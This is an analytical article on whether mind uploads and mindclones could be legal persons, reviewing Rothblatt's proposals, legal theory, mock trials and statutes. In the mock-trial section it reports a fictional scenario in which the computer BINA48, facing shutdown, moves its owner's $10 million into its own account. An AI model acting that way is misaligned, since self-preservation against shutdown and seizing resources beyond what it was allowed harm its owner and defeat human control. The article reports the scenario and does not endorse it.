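# Legal personhood for mind uploads: Martine Rothblatt's proposal and the legal debate

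## What an upload is and what the law means by a person

A mind upload is a piece of software meant to continue the mind of a particular human being, its original. No one has made one, but lawyers and futurists have argued about how the law should treat an upload that remembered its original's life, spoke in the same manner and asked for the same rights. Martine Rothblatt, a futurist and biotech executive, has made the most developed proposal. In *Virtually Human* (2014), Rothblatt argues for the civil rights of "mindclones", software minds close enough to their originals to share one identity with them. The rest of the literature is small, and its sources do not all deserve the same weight. They include some legal theory, talks, blog posts, student work and commentary on fiction.

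### Two routes to an upload

One proposal for uploading a mind is to preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, image every slice under an electron microscope and trace which neurons connect to which. A laboratory would then add data from other measurements of how the cells behave and run the whole as a computer model, called an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. An emulation matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal processes, down to some chosen level of biological detail, whereas a simulation may match them by any means.

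The other proposal is for software to rebuild a personality from the records of a person's life, such as diaries, video, recorded interviews and logs of daily activity, without using the brain itself. Rothblatt's mindclones would be made this way. By the definitions just given, even a flawless mindclone would be a simulation, because nothing in it reproduces the original person's neurons. A lawyer who thinks inner workings matter to personhood therefore has a reason to treat the two products differently, even if they sound alike in conversation.

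The routes also differ in what happens to the original. Slicing destroys the brain, so the original either is already dead or dies from the procedure. People who work in biostasis, the preservation of human bodies or brains in the hope of later revival, plan to start after death, at best within minutes of its declaration. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) notes that starting earlier would preserve the brain better, and that this best case is "ideal" only under today's law. In 2018 the start-up Nectome proposed starting while terminally ill patients were still alive, relying on California's assisted-dying statute. Scanners that don't harm the patient, such as MRI machines, lack the resolution needed for an upload. Some futurists imagine artificial parts replacing neurons a few at a time until no living brain remains, in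 which case it is unclear what the legal date of death would be.

Rebuilding from records does the original no harm. The original may live for decades beside the upload, and may quarrel with it.

These outcomes raise different legal problems. After a destructive scan, a single claimant asks to continue the life of someone whom the law has declared dead or is about to, and there is a will to execute and perhaps a homicide to investigate. If the original survives, the original and the upload both claim the same name, bank account and marriage. A destructive scan could also produce rival claimants, all of them software, since anyone who can run an upload once can presumably run it twice.

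### How far the technology has come

Emulation research has so far reached the scale of insects. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, presents a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. An adult fly has about 140,000 neurons and a human being about 86 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses by 2025 was a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. A wiring map is also not enough to emulate a brain. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral researcher Davy Deng points out that scientists have long had the full wiring diagram of a millimetre-long worm with some 300 neurons and still cannot emulate its brain activity. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems drew wide attention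 with a model of a fly's brain steering a virtual body. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing and that its engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team trained a network built on a worm's wiring to make the same kind of virtual fly body walk, so walking is weak evidence that a fly's brain has been copied. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, puts full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years away and a human one probably a few decades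 away.

Digital replicas, by contrast, are already on sale. These imitate a person's voice, look or conversation, and the consumer versions need no brain data. A user types in journals and memories, and a chatbot answers in something like the user's style. One such app is called Mind Upload. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) gives the status of mindclones as "Available in unconscious formats". That is a fair description of the market, but Rothblatt's claim for mindclones depends on their being conscious.

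The phrase "digital twin" adds to the confusion, because a model trained on many people's brains would not be an upload of any of them. Stanford University announced in November 2026 that it would build a digital twin of the human brain, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years.

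### Who counts as a legal person

In law, "person" is a technical term, most often defined as a holder of rights or duties. The Helsinki legal theorist Visa Kurki (2023) notes in *Legal Personhood* that some jurists require only one of these, while others require both. In 2014, a New York court required both and refused to grant a chimpanzee legal rights because the animal could not bear responsibilities. Kurki objects that the same test would exclude infants, whom every modern legal system treats as persons. Another definition, dominant in the civil-law countries of continental Europe, treats personhood as the capacity to hold rights, which the legal system must grant before an entity can hold any particular right. Enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War lacked that capacity, so they could not make an enforceable contract.

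An upload that could keep promises and pay damages could answer the objection that the New York court raised against the chimpanzee. It would still fail the capacity test, whatever its abilities, until a legal system gave it the status of a person.

Being a legal person is separate from having any particular set of rights. Kurki calls an adult of sound mind an active legal person, one who can run their own affairs and be held responsible for the results. An infant is a passive legal person, with rights that others must administer and no legal responsibility for its actions. A limited company is also a legal person, and in the United States it has some constitutional rights. A judge who declared an upload a legal person would therefore settle very little about whether it may vote, marry or refuse deletion.

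The number of legal persons also doesn't have to match the number of human beings. Under the common-law doctrine of coverture, a married woman's legal status was in many respects absorbed into her husband's, so that the law treated the couple as one person. This is an unhappy precedent because the wife lost her separate standing, but it bears on any scheme that would join an upload and a living original in a single legal person.

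The next distinction is between natural and fictional persons. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) discusses AI systems in general, but its account also applies to uploads. A natural person is a human being, whose rights as a person rest on facts about human nature such as dignity. The law recognises natural persons rather than creating them. A fictional person, such as a corporation, exists only because the law sets it up, and a legal body can abolish it. "Fictional" here means made, not nonexistent. Alexander and colleagues argue that when a legislature makes a river a legal person, the person is strictly an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, and the water itself remains a thing.

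Alexander and colleagues prefer the international law term "legal identity" for natural persons, because "legal person" sometimes means only a corporation in English-speaking countries. Legal identity is official recognition as a particular non-fictional person. Under the United Nations' working definition, a civil registry confers it after birth, recording details such as name, sex, and place and date of birth, and ends it by issuing a death certificate. Under international law and the law of most states, legal identity carries basic protections, including the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

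The choice between the two kinds has practical consequences for an upload. Nothing in legal theory prevents a parliament from creating a company-like person to hold an upload's money and sign its contracts. But that person would be a legal shell, as with the river, and the software inside could still be someone's property. Protecting the upload itself from sale or deletion would require something closer to legal identity, which begins at birth and ends at death.

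### Birth, death and the upload

National codes draw the same boundaries. *Analysis of Arnim Zola's Mind Upload into a Computer* (Kanpai, Prabhananda and colleagues, 2025) quotes the two clearest examples. The article is by seven law undergraduates at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and concerns a Marvel film villain who moves his mind into a computer before dying in 1972, but the provisions it quotes are real. Section 1 of the German Civil Code reads, in translation, "The legal capacity of a human being begins at the completion of birth," but does not say when that capacity ends. Under Section 15 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code, personality starts with "the full completion of birth as a living child" and ends at death. The Thai section also lets an unborn child hold rights, provided that it is later born alive.

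An upload treated as a new being cannot meet either rule. The German section refers to human beings and to birth, and neither term obviously covers software switched on in a data centre. The Thai section requires a living child. Kanpai and colleagues find some hope in the provision on the unborn, which they read as proof that Thai law can extend personhood beyond those already born. They are right, but the provision helps an upload very little because it still requires a later live birth.

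The upload might instead claim to be its original, and so to have been born when the original was. If the scan killed the original, the Thai rule ended that personality at death, so the upload would be claiming a status that no longer exists. The German section does not say when personality ends, but the UN definition of legal identity, which includes a death certificate, supports the same conclusion. If the original is alive, it already has the personality that began at that birth, and neither code provides for two holders of the same personality. The argument could succeed only if a court first accepted that the upload and the original are the same person. The codes give no test for that, because human beings have always been identified by their bodies.

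The end of an upload's legal personhood is also hard to define. An operator can pause an upload, restore it from a backup or run an old version again, and it is unclear which of these events, if any, a registrar should treat as a death.

No human upload exists, so no court has ruled on one. The closest settled law concerns AI systems. Alexander and colleagues find that wherever the law has ruled on the status of these systems, it classes them as objects, never as subjects with rights and duties. An upload is software, so its lawyers would presumably have to begin by arguing that it doesn't belong in that class. Kanpai and colleagues reach the same result from Hans Kelsen's legal theory, in which a person is simply a set of rights and duties laid down by legal norms. They conclude that an upload, however intelligent or self-aware, stays "legally invisible" until a legal system acknowledges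 it.

### What divides the writers

For many writers, whether an upload is a person depends on whether it is conscious, and neuroscientists cannot say how to determine that. Of the researchers the McGovern Institute consulted, Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness to a machine could be possible. Caitlin Lienkaemper accepts that a detailed simulation might be conscious but doubts that any current theory would justify trusting a measurement of its consciousness.

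Whether an upload is the same person as its original is a separate question, because a conscious upload could still be a new person. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 people who work in biostasis, a group with reason to be hopeful. The respondents thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first, but they disagreed about whether it would bring back the person or only produce a copy. If an upload is a copy, it may deserve rights of its own but have no claim to the original's property.

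The writers also disagree about who decides what counts as a person. Kurki reports that many legal scholars think a legal system can make almost anything a person, which would leave the status of uploads to legislatures. Alexander and colleagues, however, hold that natural persons already have their status and the law recognises it. If uploads were natural persons, a statute denying them personhood could be mistaken, as the statutes on slavery were.

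## Rothblatt's case for one legal person in two forms

Rothblatt wants the law to treat a living original and a faithful upload as a single person. She trained as a lawyer, founded Sirius Satellite Radio and then started the biotech company United Therapeutics to find a treatment for her daughter's lung disease. She also founded the Terasem Movement, a Florida charity whose purpose, according to its *International Human Rights Day and the Terasem Colloquium* (2007), includes teaching the public that greatly extending human life is practical and necessary. Several of her papers on uploads are works of advocacy published in Terasem's own journals.

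### The argument of *Virtually Human*

A mindclone combines a mindfile with mindware. The mindfile is the stored record of a person's memories, manner, beliefs and feelings, which Rothblatt thinks most people already build whenever they post, film or send messages. Mindware would be a kind of operating system for personality. Hiscott's *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones* quotes a passage from the book in which Rothblatt compares mindware's settings to the sliders in editing software. Mindware would think and feel as human minds generally do, then adjust the sliders to fit one person's mindfile. The resulting mindclone would know it was that person's software counterpart. Rothblatt told Hiscott she was "pretty convinced" that more than half of a typical American's memories and daily experiences already existed in digital form. That estimate seems high, since records of what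 people bought and posted leave out much of what they felt.

Rothblatt expects such software to be conscious because brains are physical. According to Kirkus Reviews' review of *Virtually Human*, she argues that consciousness must arise from the interaction of neurons unless it is something mystical, and that a machine need not copy a brain to achieve it, just as a plane flies without copying a bird. In *Q&A with Futurist Martine Rothblatt* (Regalado 2014), she says that to deny cyberconsciousness, her word for consciousness arising in software, is "to deny we live in a physical universe". But someone can believe that consciousness is entirely physical and still think it depends on features of living tissue that a program built from diaries and video would lack. The plane analogy is also limited, because it is harder to tell whether a machine is conscious than whether a plane is flying.

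Rothblatt reasons in the book that a person remains the same even though their thoughts and behaviour change over the years. She argues that a mindclone with the same consciousness and memories is likewise the same person, separated from the original in space rather than in time. Her 2009 essay *What Are Mindclones?* sets out the case at more length. It defines identity as a unique pattern of thinking that can occur in two or more "substrates", the materials a mind runs on, much as a voice can be in two places at once by telephone. She expects most originals and their mindclones to synchronise a shared mindfile continuously. According to The Escapist's critical review, *Would You Clone Your Mind to Live Forever?*, the book keeps this idea, and the original and the mindclone cast the same vote and receive the same jury summons.

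Rothblatt then argues from history that such a being must have rights. She told Regalado that people who say software "will never have the same humanity as flesh" remind her of the 19th-century claim that black people lacked the consciousness of white people. She hopes to spare software minds the long struggles for rights of African Americans, women, and gay and lesbian people. The comparison is a good reason to be wary of hastily denying them rights. But nobody had honest grounds to doubt that enslaved people were conscious, whereas the dispute here is about whether mindware is conscious.

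### Three conditions for an ID

In the book, Rothblatt proposes government approval of mindware and a year-long assessment led by a cyberpsychologist, a psychologist who specialises in software minds. She had described the procedure in detail in a 2010 blog post, *What if the Mindware Is Buggy*. A mindclone would apply to a government vital records agency for a digital ID showing that it has the same identity as its original, and the agency would require three things.

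The original must swear that the two share one identity. For at least a year, the mindclone must have shown the same mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. The original must also accept that any reward or penalty given to the mindclone applies to the original too. That would be hard to fit into criminal law, which normally punishes people for their own acts and intentions. In a later interview about the book with Knowledge at Wharton, Rothblatt said the "major legal issues" to come include whether a human is responsible for everything their virtual human does.

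The mindclone must also show that its mindfile and mindware meet the agency's standards. The mindfile has to be large enough to reflect the original's mind comprehensively, and the government would certify mindware as safe and effective, as it does medicines and medical devices. In 2014 Rothblatt named the US Food and Drug Administration as the likely regulator. The analogy with medicines has a gap. Rothblatt, who heads a drug company, told Knowledge at Wharton that a drug trial needs a hypothesis with an "either-or answer", which is its end point, but the only end point she has proposed for mindware is the judgement of psychologists who talk to the software. Certification would therefore rest on much the same evidence as the last condition.

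To meet that condition, which Rothblatt says the agency "may well" impose, one or more psychologists would spend perhaps an hour a week with the original and the mindclone for at least a year, then attest that the two are one. She models this on gender recognition. When she wrote the post, she says, government agencies generally wanted a psychologist's letter, based on a year or more of therapy, before changing the sex on a transgender person's ID. Rothblatt, a transgender woman, met psychologists over a period of years to obtain her own documents, and she draws the same comparison in the book. Her 2013 book chapter, *Mindclone Technoselves*, calls such a procedure a "real life test", in which someone lives for a year according to a belief about their own gender or identity and persuades one or two mental health professionals that the belief is strong and lasting. Rothblatt thinks people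 trust what lasts, and the blog post adds naturalisation as a precedent because immigrants must live in a country for some years before becoming citizens.

The comparison with gender recognition fails on the question where the scheme most needs it, which is whether the upload is conscious. A psychologist assessing a transgender patient already knows that the patient is conscious and asks what the patient believes and how firmly, but a cyberpsychologist would first have to find out whether the upload is conscious at all. A year's persistence also means little in software, because a program can keep a personality steady for as long as it runs.

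### Beings that fail the test

In the 2010 post, Rothblatt proposes that every humanly conscious software being, or beman, get a birth certificate when its consciousness begins. If it later qualifies as a mindclone, its identity would merge with the original's. Until then, or if it fails to qualify, its creator would owe it what a parent owes a child. Abandoning, neglecting or killing it would be a crime. A creator who deliberately made a tortured beman could face a "wrongful life" claim. Creators could also be liable for what their bemans do. Rothblatt applies these duties to organisations too, so a software company could have parental duties to many bemans.

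Rothblatt sees no tenable alternative. If failed mindclones were pets or property, an owner could kill a humanly conscious being because it "did not turn out precisely as intended". She doubts that the public would tolerate this after hearing bemans beg for their lives.

A human child becomes an adult at 18 without passing a test, but a beman would have to convince the government that it was made with certified tools and that up to three psychologists considered it equivalent to an adult human. Its creator would have to help it qualify, and failing to make a reasonable effort might count as child abuse. If the creator was unwilling, social services would take over. A beman that qualified would have the same rights and obligations as any human being, while one that never did would remain a ward of its family or the state.

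The hard cases are beings whose mindware could produce human consciousness but has no government certificate. Rothblatt would send these to a panel of psychologists and medical ethicists, which a beman could reach online if it felt trapped by its creator. The being would receive an adult ID if the panel agreed that it valued human rights. This is inconsistent with the post's summary, where Rothblatt writes that beings made with uncertified mindware would generally count as pets, protected only against wanton cruelty. An owner could use that rule to argue that the being had no right to go before the panel.

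### Immigrants and birth certificates

In an earlier talk, which Terasem published in May 2009, Rothblatt (2009) took a different approach and suggested treating each new software person as an immigrant from cyberspace. New arrivals could live, work, save money and have due process rights, and those who wanted citizenship could earn it through the real life test. The model suits a beman better than a mindclone, because if a mindclone is the same person as its American original, it is already a citizen.

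She also expected American states, which create corporations, to compete to offer software beings corporate personhood because those beings would bring wealth. That status alone would not protect the software from its owner.

Rothblatt looked to the courts for full rights. She argued that registrars follow court orders to put an adoptive mother on a birth certificate or to change an F to an M. If a judge ordered a certificate for BINA48, the conscious computer in Terasem's mock trials, with both parents listed as "unknown", the registrar would therefore have to issue it, and BINA48 would be a natural-born citizen. This argument confuses the record of a birth with the birth itself. In both of her examples someone has been born, and the court amends the entry. American citizenship by birth comes from the birth, and the certificate is only evidence of it, so the federal government could contest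 a certificate that recorded no birth. Listing the parents as unknown is also hard to reconcile with the blog post of the following year, in which every beman has a creator with a parent's duties.

Rothblatt thought the law on software persons would wait until someone had demonstrated cyberconsciousness, since she did not expect judges to act on argument alone. Space law followed a similar order, with the first space treaty coming in 1967, ten years after Sputnik.

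### The mock trials

In 2003, Rothblatt organised a mock hearing on whether a computer could bring a lawsuit, held at the International Bar Association's meeting in San Francisco. In the case, BINA48 sued its fictional manufacturer, Exabit Corporation. Natale (2007) reports in a Terasem journal that the mock judge refused an injunction and dismissed the case, doubting that a court could grant standing without the legislature. In a second mock case, in 2005, two judges split on the same question.

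In the next case, BINA48 was the defendant. Charlie Fairfax, a fictional veteran who has lost his right arm, acquires BINA48 to help operate an artificial limb. With its assistance he wins $10 million in an online game. He then plans to shut BINA48 down, so it moves the money to its own account, and Fairfax sues in Alabama. Gene Natale, a law teacher playing the judge, ruled in December 2006 that he could not tell whether BINA48 was conscious or competent to assist in its own defence, and he ordered three AI experts to examine it. Meanwhile, in his mock ruling (Natale, 2007), he deemed it a "quasi-person" for jurisdiction only. He relied partly on Alabama's tax code, which defines a person to include "any other entity of any kind". He argued that if the state could sue BINA48 for taxes, other people could sue it too.

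The session of 10 December 2007 appears to have been the hearing that Natale ordered. In *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, the anthropologist Farman (2019) describes attending it. The judge asked whether BINA48 was competent to stand trial or whether this was equivalent to "suing a toaster oven". He heard only from experts whom Terasem had assembled, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the futurist philosopher Max More, and not from a plaintiff or defendant. He then pronounced BINA48 a juridical person with autonomy and awareness, and the audience cheered.

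None of these rulings is legally binding. The parties were fictional, and Rosellini (2007), who acted as Fairfax's lawyer, credits a member of Terasem's IT staff with playing the plaintiff. The 2007 ruling is also poor evidence of what a real court would do, because the organisation that wanted the result had designed the case and chosen the experts. The 2003 refusal is more informative, because the judge ruled against the computer even though its advocate had organised the event, and a real judge could easily adopt his reason, that the legislature must act first. The rulings did not decide whether BINA48 was the same person as any human being, so even a victory in a real court on those facts would have helped bemans but left the mindclone's claim to a shared identity untested.

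### The Terasem experiment

In Terasem's *Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, Rothblatt (2008) proposed an experiment to provide the demonstration she thought the law needed. It would test whether software could regenerate a person's consciousness from a mindfile. Volunteers would build their mindfiles on websites such as Terasem's CyBeRev, which included more than 100,000 questions developed by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. They would have to consent specifically to revival as software, and could choose whether to accept a later transfer into a physical body.

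A candidate version of mindware would extract settings from one volunteer's file and combine them with the file to make a unique operating system. If the system showed no autonomy, the engineers would revise the mindware and try again. If it showed autonomy, they would have to attend to its needs, including access to communication and information, and prepare it for testing.

Psychologists would do the measuring, for 25 hours before the attempt and 25 hours after. Rothblatt proposed a threshold of 0.8 for the correlation between two separate teams of two psychologists, "all agreeing" that the software represented the same consciousness as the original. At that level, she argued, one could call the software the conscious continuation of the human being. She chose psychologists because society already relies on them to determine mental states.

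The experiment has no known result. It needs working mindware, and in 2010 Rothblatt wrote that how mindware would do its job "still seems magical". Hiscott noted around the time of the book's release that mindware did not yet exist, and products sold as mindclones today are still only digital replicas.

Even a success would prove less than Rothblatt hoped. Agreement between the teams would show that the psychologists were consistent, but a good imitation could still fool all four of them. The danger is considerable because, by her own description, mindware adjusts itself to "mimic the patterns of thinking" of the original. Engineers would be tuning it to produce the signs the psychologists were looking for.

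### Can anyone certify consciousness?

Rothblatt replies that people can agree on whether consciousness exists even though it is subjective. Hiscott compares the process to a trial by jury. The comparison has some merit, since courts decide questions about other minds, such as whether a defendant meant to kill, without certainty. An agency that demanded proof of consciousness would never issue an ID to anyone. But jurors judging intent already know that the defendant has a mind much like their own, which an agency assessing an upload would not know.

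Rothblatt told Knowledge at Wharton that cyberpsychologists would be able to tell a conscious being from "a fancy puppet". In reply to those who think only a biological brain can feel pain, she asked whether a replica built molecule by molecule wouldn't feel the same pain. This is a serious argument for such a replica, and perhaps for a very detailed emulation, but it gives little support to the case for a mindclone, which doesn't copy a brain.

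Rothblatt's 2013 chapter defines "cyberconscious" as having consciousness that arises from software, "as determined by psychological experts" certified in consciousness studies. This could work as a legal rule, since the law often allows an expert's finding to decide a case, but the experts could be wrong. A legislature adopting the rule would still have to weigh the harm of leaving a conscious being as property against the harm of giving a vote to software that is not conscious.

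### Can the original vouch for the copy?

Even if the mindclone is conscious, it may be a different person from the original. In the comments on Rothblatt's 2009 essay, one reader argued that the two must be separate beings if either can die while the other lives. Another imagined the mindclone in a robot body indistinguishable from the original's, and a gunman who makes the original choose which of them to kill. The reader was sure that the original would sacrifice the copy, and added that if the two stood side by side, no single person would see through all four eyes.

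Rothblatt had faced a similar challenge at her talks. She answered that if her mindclone could have a body like hers or better, she would be no worse off for being killed, "save for the trauma of the killing". She says her critics think a person is a body, whereas she thinks a person is a mind. A reply in the comments, evidently hers, adds that if the original feels pain that the copy does not, this is no different from her past self feeling pain that she does not feel today.

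The distinction between mind and body does not answer the point about four eyes, which concerns two separate streams of experience. The comparison with time is stronger, but it is of limited use to a court because a past self cannot dispute an instruction to the bank, as a mindclone could. The Escapist's reviewer also raises the practical question of how much a mindclone can grow before it is a new person and no longer a twin. Rothblatt held in 2009 that a mindclone and its original would remain one person even after years apart, but by the time of the book she accepted that a mindclone might "divorce" its original and become a legal individual.

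Her procedure also relies heavily on the original's testimony. An original who had quarrelled with the mindclone could refuse to swear. An original who wanted to be rid of it would have a motive to swear falsely, because her rules let an original end a certified mindclone but treat killing a beman as murder.

An original who died in the scan cannot swear to anything or sit with psychologists for a year afterwards. The same is true of the people for whom Terasem built CyBeRev, which is meant to make their recovery possible after death. An emulation made from the scan would also have no mindfile to submit. The 2008 experiment suggests a partial remedy, since psychologists could interview a person in life and the software later, but the dead person still could not vouch for a mindclone they had never met. If the agency applied the 2010 conditions as written, an upload first run after its original's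 death would have no claim to the original's identity. It would be a beman, and its creator would be its legal parent until it qualified as an adult.

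## Other grounds for granting or refusing personhood

Other writers have proposed grounds for personhood that, unlike Rothblatt's conditions, don't depend on the original person's word. Most of them wrote about AI systems in general, so applying their arguments to uploads is often an inference.

### Property, protected thing or human being

Kamil Muzyka is one of the few writers who address uploads directly. Muzyka's short blog post *The Right to be Uploaded* (2013) describes three statuses that the law could give an upload.

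If an upload were property, its owner could pause, rewind or erase it. Muzyka expects companies to put such uploads to work in servant robots, but says they would first have to damage the uploads' minds severely to prevent aggression or depression. A milder rule would treat the upload like human remains, which the law protects from desecration. Muzyka imagines a family who keep a dead relative's upload as others keep an urn, because they "just can't let go". They switch it on for birthdays and anniversaries, and he thinks being kept this way could drive anyone insane.

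The law could also protect the upload without making it a person, roughly as it protects livestock. Owners could not harmfully alter it and could dispose of it only as a statute allowed, but they could still send it to do lethal jobs that need a human touch. Muzyka compares the upload's position to that of a Roman slave, a "talking instrument". He considers this outcome plausible because, he says, most lawyers tie humanity to having a body and human parents.

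Muzyka argues for full human personhood by treating an upload as a prosthesis. A person remains a human being after brain damage, an organ transplant or the loss of a limb. He reasons that if a prosthetic arm controlled by the brain is part of its wearer's body, then an upload is a prosthetic brain that still contains the human being. It would only need further prostheses, such as a robot body, to move around.

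The argument is strongest when artificial parts replace a patient's neurons a few at a time, because nobody could say which operation ended the patient's personhood. It is weaker when the upload comes from a brain scan. A prosthetic arm belongs to its wearer because the wearer's brain controls it, and once the brain is gone, it is unclear whom the new part belongs to. If the original person is still alive, the upload replaces nothing. An upload built from diaries and video is even less like a prosthesis because it does not take over the work of any organ.

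Muzyka considers three ways of handling an upload whose original is alive. The original could keep it paused as insurance, to be started after the original's death. This avoids having two claimants to one life, but if the upload has already run and is conscious, pausing it for decades is harsh. Or the upload could spend three to five years in tutelage, with the original countersigning most of its decisions, and then become a separate adult. Muzyka acknowledges that this rule could make the upload of a five-year-old a legal adult when the child was only ten. He rejects tutelage that lasts until the original dies, because the upload would then gain all the original's rights and so have a motive for murder.

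His remaining suggestion is to make the upload independent immediately, as the original's adult descendant. It would have the same surname but its own first name, and would be responsible for its own actions. It would not share the original's copyrights or seats on company boards. This is the tidiest arrangement, but it gives up the claim that the upload is the original, so the upload's personhood needs a separate justification, which the prosthesis argument doesn't provide.

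### Hubbard's capacity test

In *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), F. Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, imagines a university computer system that announces it is a person and refuses to be a slave. He argues that any artificial entity with the capacities on which humans base their own claim to personhood should have a presumptive right to own itself. In his view, refusing that right merely because the entity is artificial would contradict the liberal principle that beings with equal faculties deserve equal standing.

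Hubbard would judge those capacities by behaviour. The entity must interact with its surroundings and show complex thought and communication. It must also have a sense of being a self with a plan for its life, which means caring about its survival and some purpose beyond it. The purpose can be modest. Hubbard borrows the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who enjoys counting blades of grass. Finally, the entity must be able to live in a community with other persons. It must understand their point of view and keep to terms that benefit both sides, but it need not care about them or have a sense of justice.

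An upload that behaved like its original would easily pass Hubbard's test, because it would already have a life plan and a lifetime's experience of living among people. Nobody would have to decide whether it was its original, so the test suits Muzyka's adult descendant well. However, a good imitation could also pass, and the same weakness affects Rothblatt's psychologists. Hubbard deliberately avoids the question of what consciousness is, pointing out that the law deals with human personhood without having answered it.

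Passing Hubbard's test would give an upload little beyond freedom from ownership. Hubbard leaves voting, marriage and public office for later, and he would let a government withhold even self-ownership for a very good reason, such as a threat to human dominance. He also suggests that an artificial person might have to repay the cost of making it, up to what it could afford. An upload could therefore start out owing money to the company that ran the scan.

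Hubbard discusses copied human minds mainly in one paragraph, which he places under modified humans rather than machines. He allows that a purely digital copy could arguably pass his test. He asks, but does not answer, whether the law would treat the copy as a machine running a simulation or as the same human being, whether it could demand support from its original as a child can from a parent, and whether to limit the number of copies. In an earlier passage on duplicates in general, he says that limits might be necessary but would be very hard to draft and enforce.

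### Legal identity or a company

Alexander and colleagues argue from the needs of the legal system, asking which classification would keep the law free of contradictory or ad hoc rulings once some AI systems act much as people do. Owners may want to marry a companion robot, leave it money or set it free, but the law allows none of these with an object.

Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer legal identity for a restricted class of hypothetical systems with sufficiently human-like capabilities, and would leave the chatbots of 2025 as objects. They think corporate-style personhood would solve too little, although it looks like a cautious middle course. Its protection would last only as long as it suited public policy, and it could not serve as a first step because a corporation can never become a natural person. They also warn against hybrid statuses, citing slavery in American law, which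 treated enslaved people partly as persons and partly as things. An upload that could argue with its owner would be more like a slave than a cow, so the same objection might apply to Muzyka's protected thing.

Applying their argument about AI to uploads is an inference, but part of it applies fairly easily, because an upload would be human-like by design and the marriage and the bequests would already exist in the original's name. But Alexander and colleagues reserve legal identity for systems that are "suitably individuated", or separate enough to count as one being, so an upload running in forty copies might not qualify.

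American courts have given corporations constitutional rights such as free speech, but corporations are a weak analogy for software minds. Courts have mostly protected a corporation as an association of people who already had rights, which it asserts on their behalf. Hubbard counts at least seven justices in *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court case on corporate political spending, who agreed that corporate rights exist solely to serve the human beings behind the corporation. A software mind has no shareholders whose rights it could assert. An upload has a slightly stronger case because it was made from a person with rights, but that person can assert those rights directly while alive and no longer has them after death.

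A company could still be useful to an upload. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre 2026) reports that Delaware is exploring a kind of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. Hoel and Aguirre oppose the idea because it would give the agent corporate rights in practice. An upload could run such a company too, though the upload's own files would remain someone's property.

### The case for refusing

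The simplest reason for denying an upload rights is that no legislature has granted it any. Legal positivists such as Kelsen hold that law consists of the rules that recognised authorities lay down, so for them an upload has no legal rights at present, however human it seems. Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, similarly writes in *From Slaves to Synths?*, a draft book chapter, that actual recognition "remains in the gift of the state", although some theorists think that legal personality can be deserved.

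The positivist view seems to describe accurately how courts and registrars work. It also accurately described the legal status of enslaved people, but that gave legislators no reason to keep them enslaved. On this view, an upload must seek personhood from the legislature, which still has to decide what the law should be. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026), who teaches law at the University of San Francisco, argues instead that personhood is a question of common law, the law that judges develop case by case, and urges courts to stop passing it to legislatures.

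Chesterman also gives reasons for a legislature to refuse. He says most legal systems could make an AI system a person, but none has to, and all should refrain for now. Some advocates want AI personhood so that there is someone to sue when no human being is clearly to blame for an accident. Chesterman replies that companies could then use their products to avoid liability, and that damages against a self-driving car are worthless if the car owns nothing. Other advocates appeal to justice. He replies that today's systems only simulate feeling, and that a machine that sounds human has no more claim to legal standing than an eloquent parrot. He does not rule out personhood for a future system, but it would have to demonstrably experience the world, feel obligation and be able to explain why it acts.

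These reasons concern AI, and some apply to uploads better than others. The worry about worthless damages is weaker if the upload has its own money, though a company might still blame the upload for faults in the software it runs on. The remark about simulation is a stronger objection to a mindclone than to a detailed emulation, which would reproduce the brain's own processes. Neither could easily show that it experiences the world, but the law has never required humans to show this either.

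Hoel and Aguirre hold in a November 2026 working paper that natural personhood requires more than consciousness: it needs a unified experience, with real pleasures and pains, that belongs to one subject and endures over time. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that the swarm-like nature of the most advanced AI systems makes them even less suitable as persons. An emulation of one human brain might meet this standard better than any current AI system, at least if its operator did not merge it with others.

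Endurance also matters for duties, because someone who signs a contract or receives a prison sentence has to be there later to fulfil it. An upload, or its operator, might delete the memory of a promise, weaken its sense of guilt or restore a version from before the crime. Hubbard's community requires members to answer for violating one another's rights, which would be hard to enforce against such a being. Human minds also change through age, illness and drink, and the law generally holds people to their debts anyway, but people can't usually choose or undo these changes. A legislature could require a log of every alteration, or make it an offence for an upload to edit itself to escape its obligations. If the concern is that an owner could edit the upload, that is a reason to end the ownership rather than to refuse personhood.

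### Laws that already refuse

Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI in advance. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), enacted in 2022, provides that AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment "shall not be granted personhood", though existing companies and municipalities keep theirs. According to Liebman, the bill's sponsor warned colleagues about an orangutan with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

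Idaho's section defines none of its terms. An upload's lawyer could argue that its intelligence is human and merely copied, but a court would more likely call it artificial intelligence or call the server an inanimate object. The lawyer could better argue that the section only bars granting personhood, which the upload already has if it really is the same person as its original.

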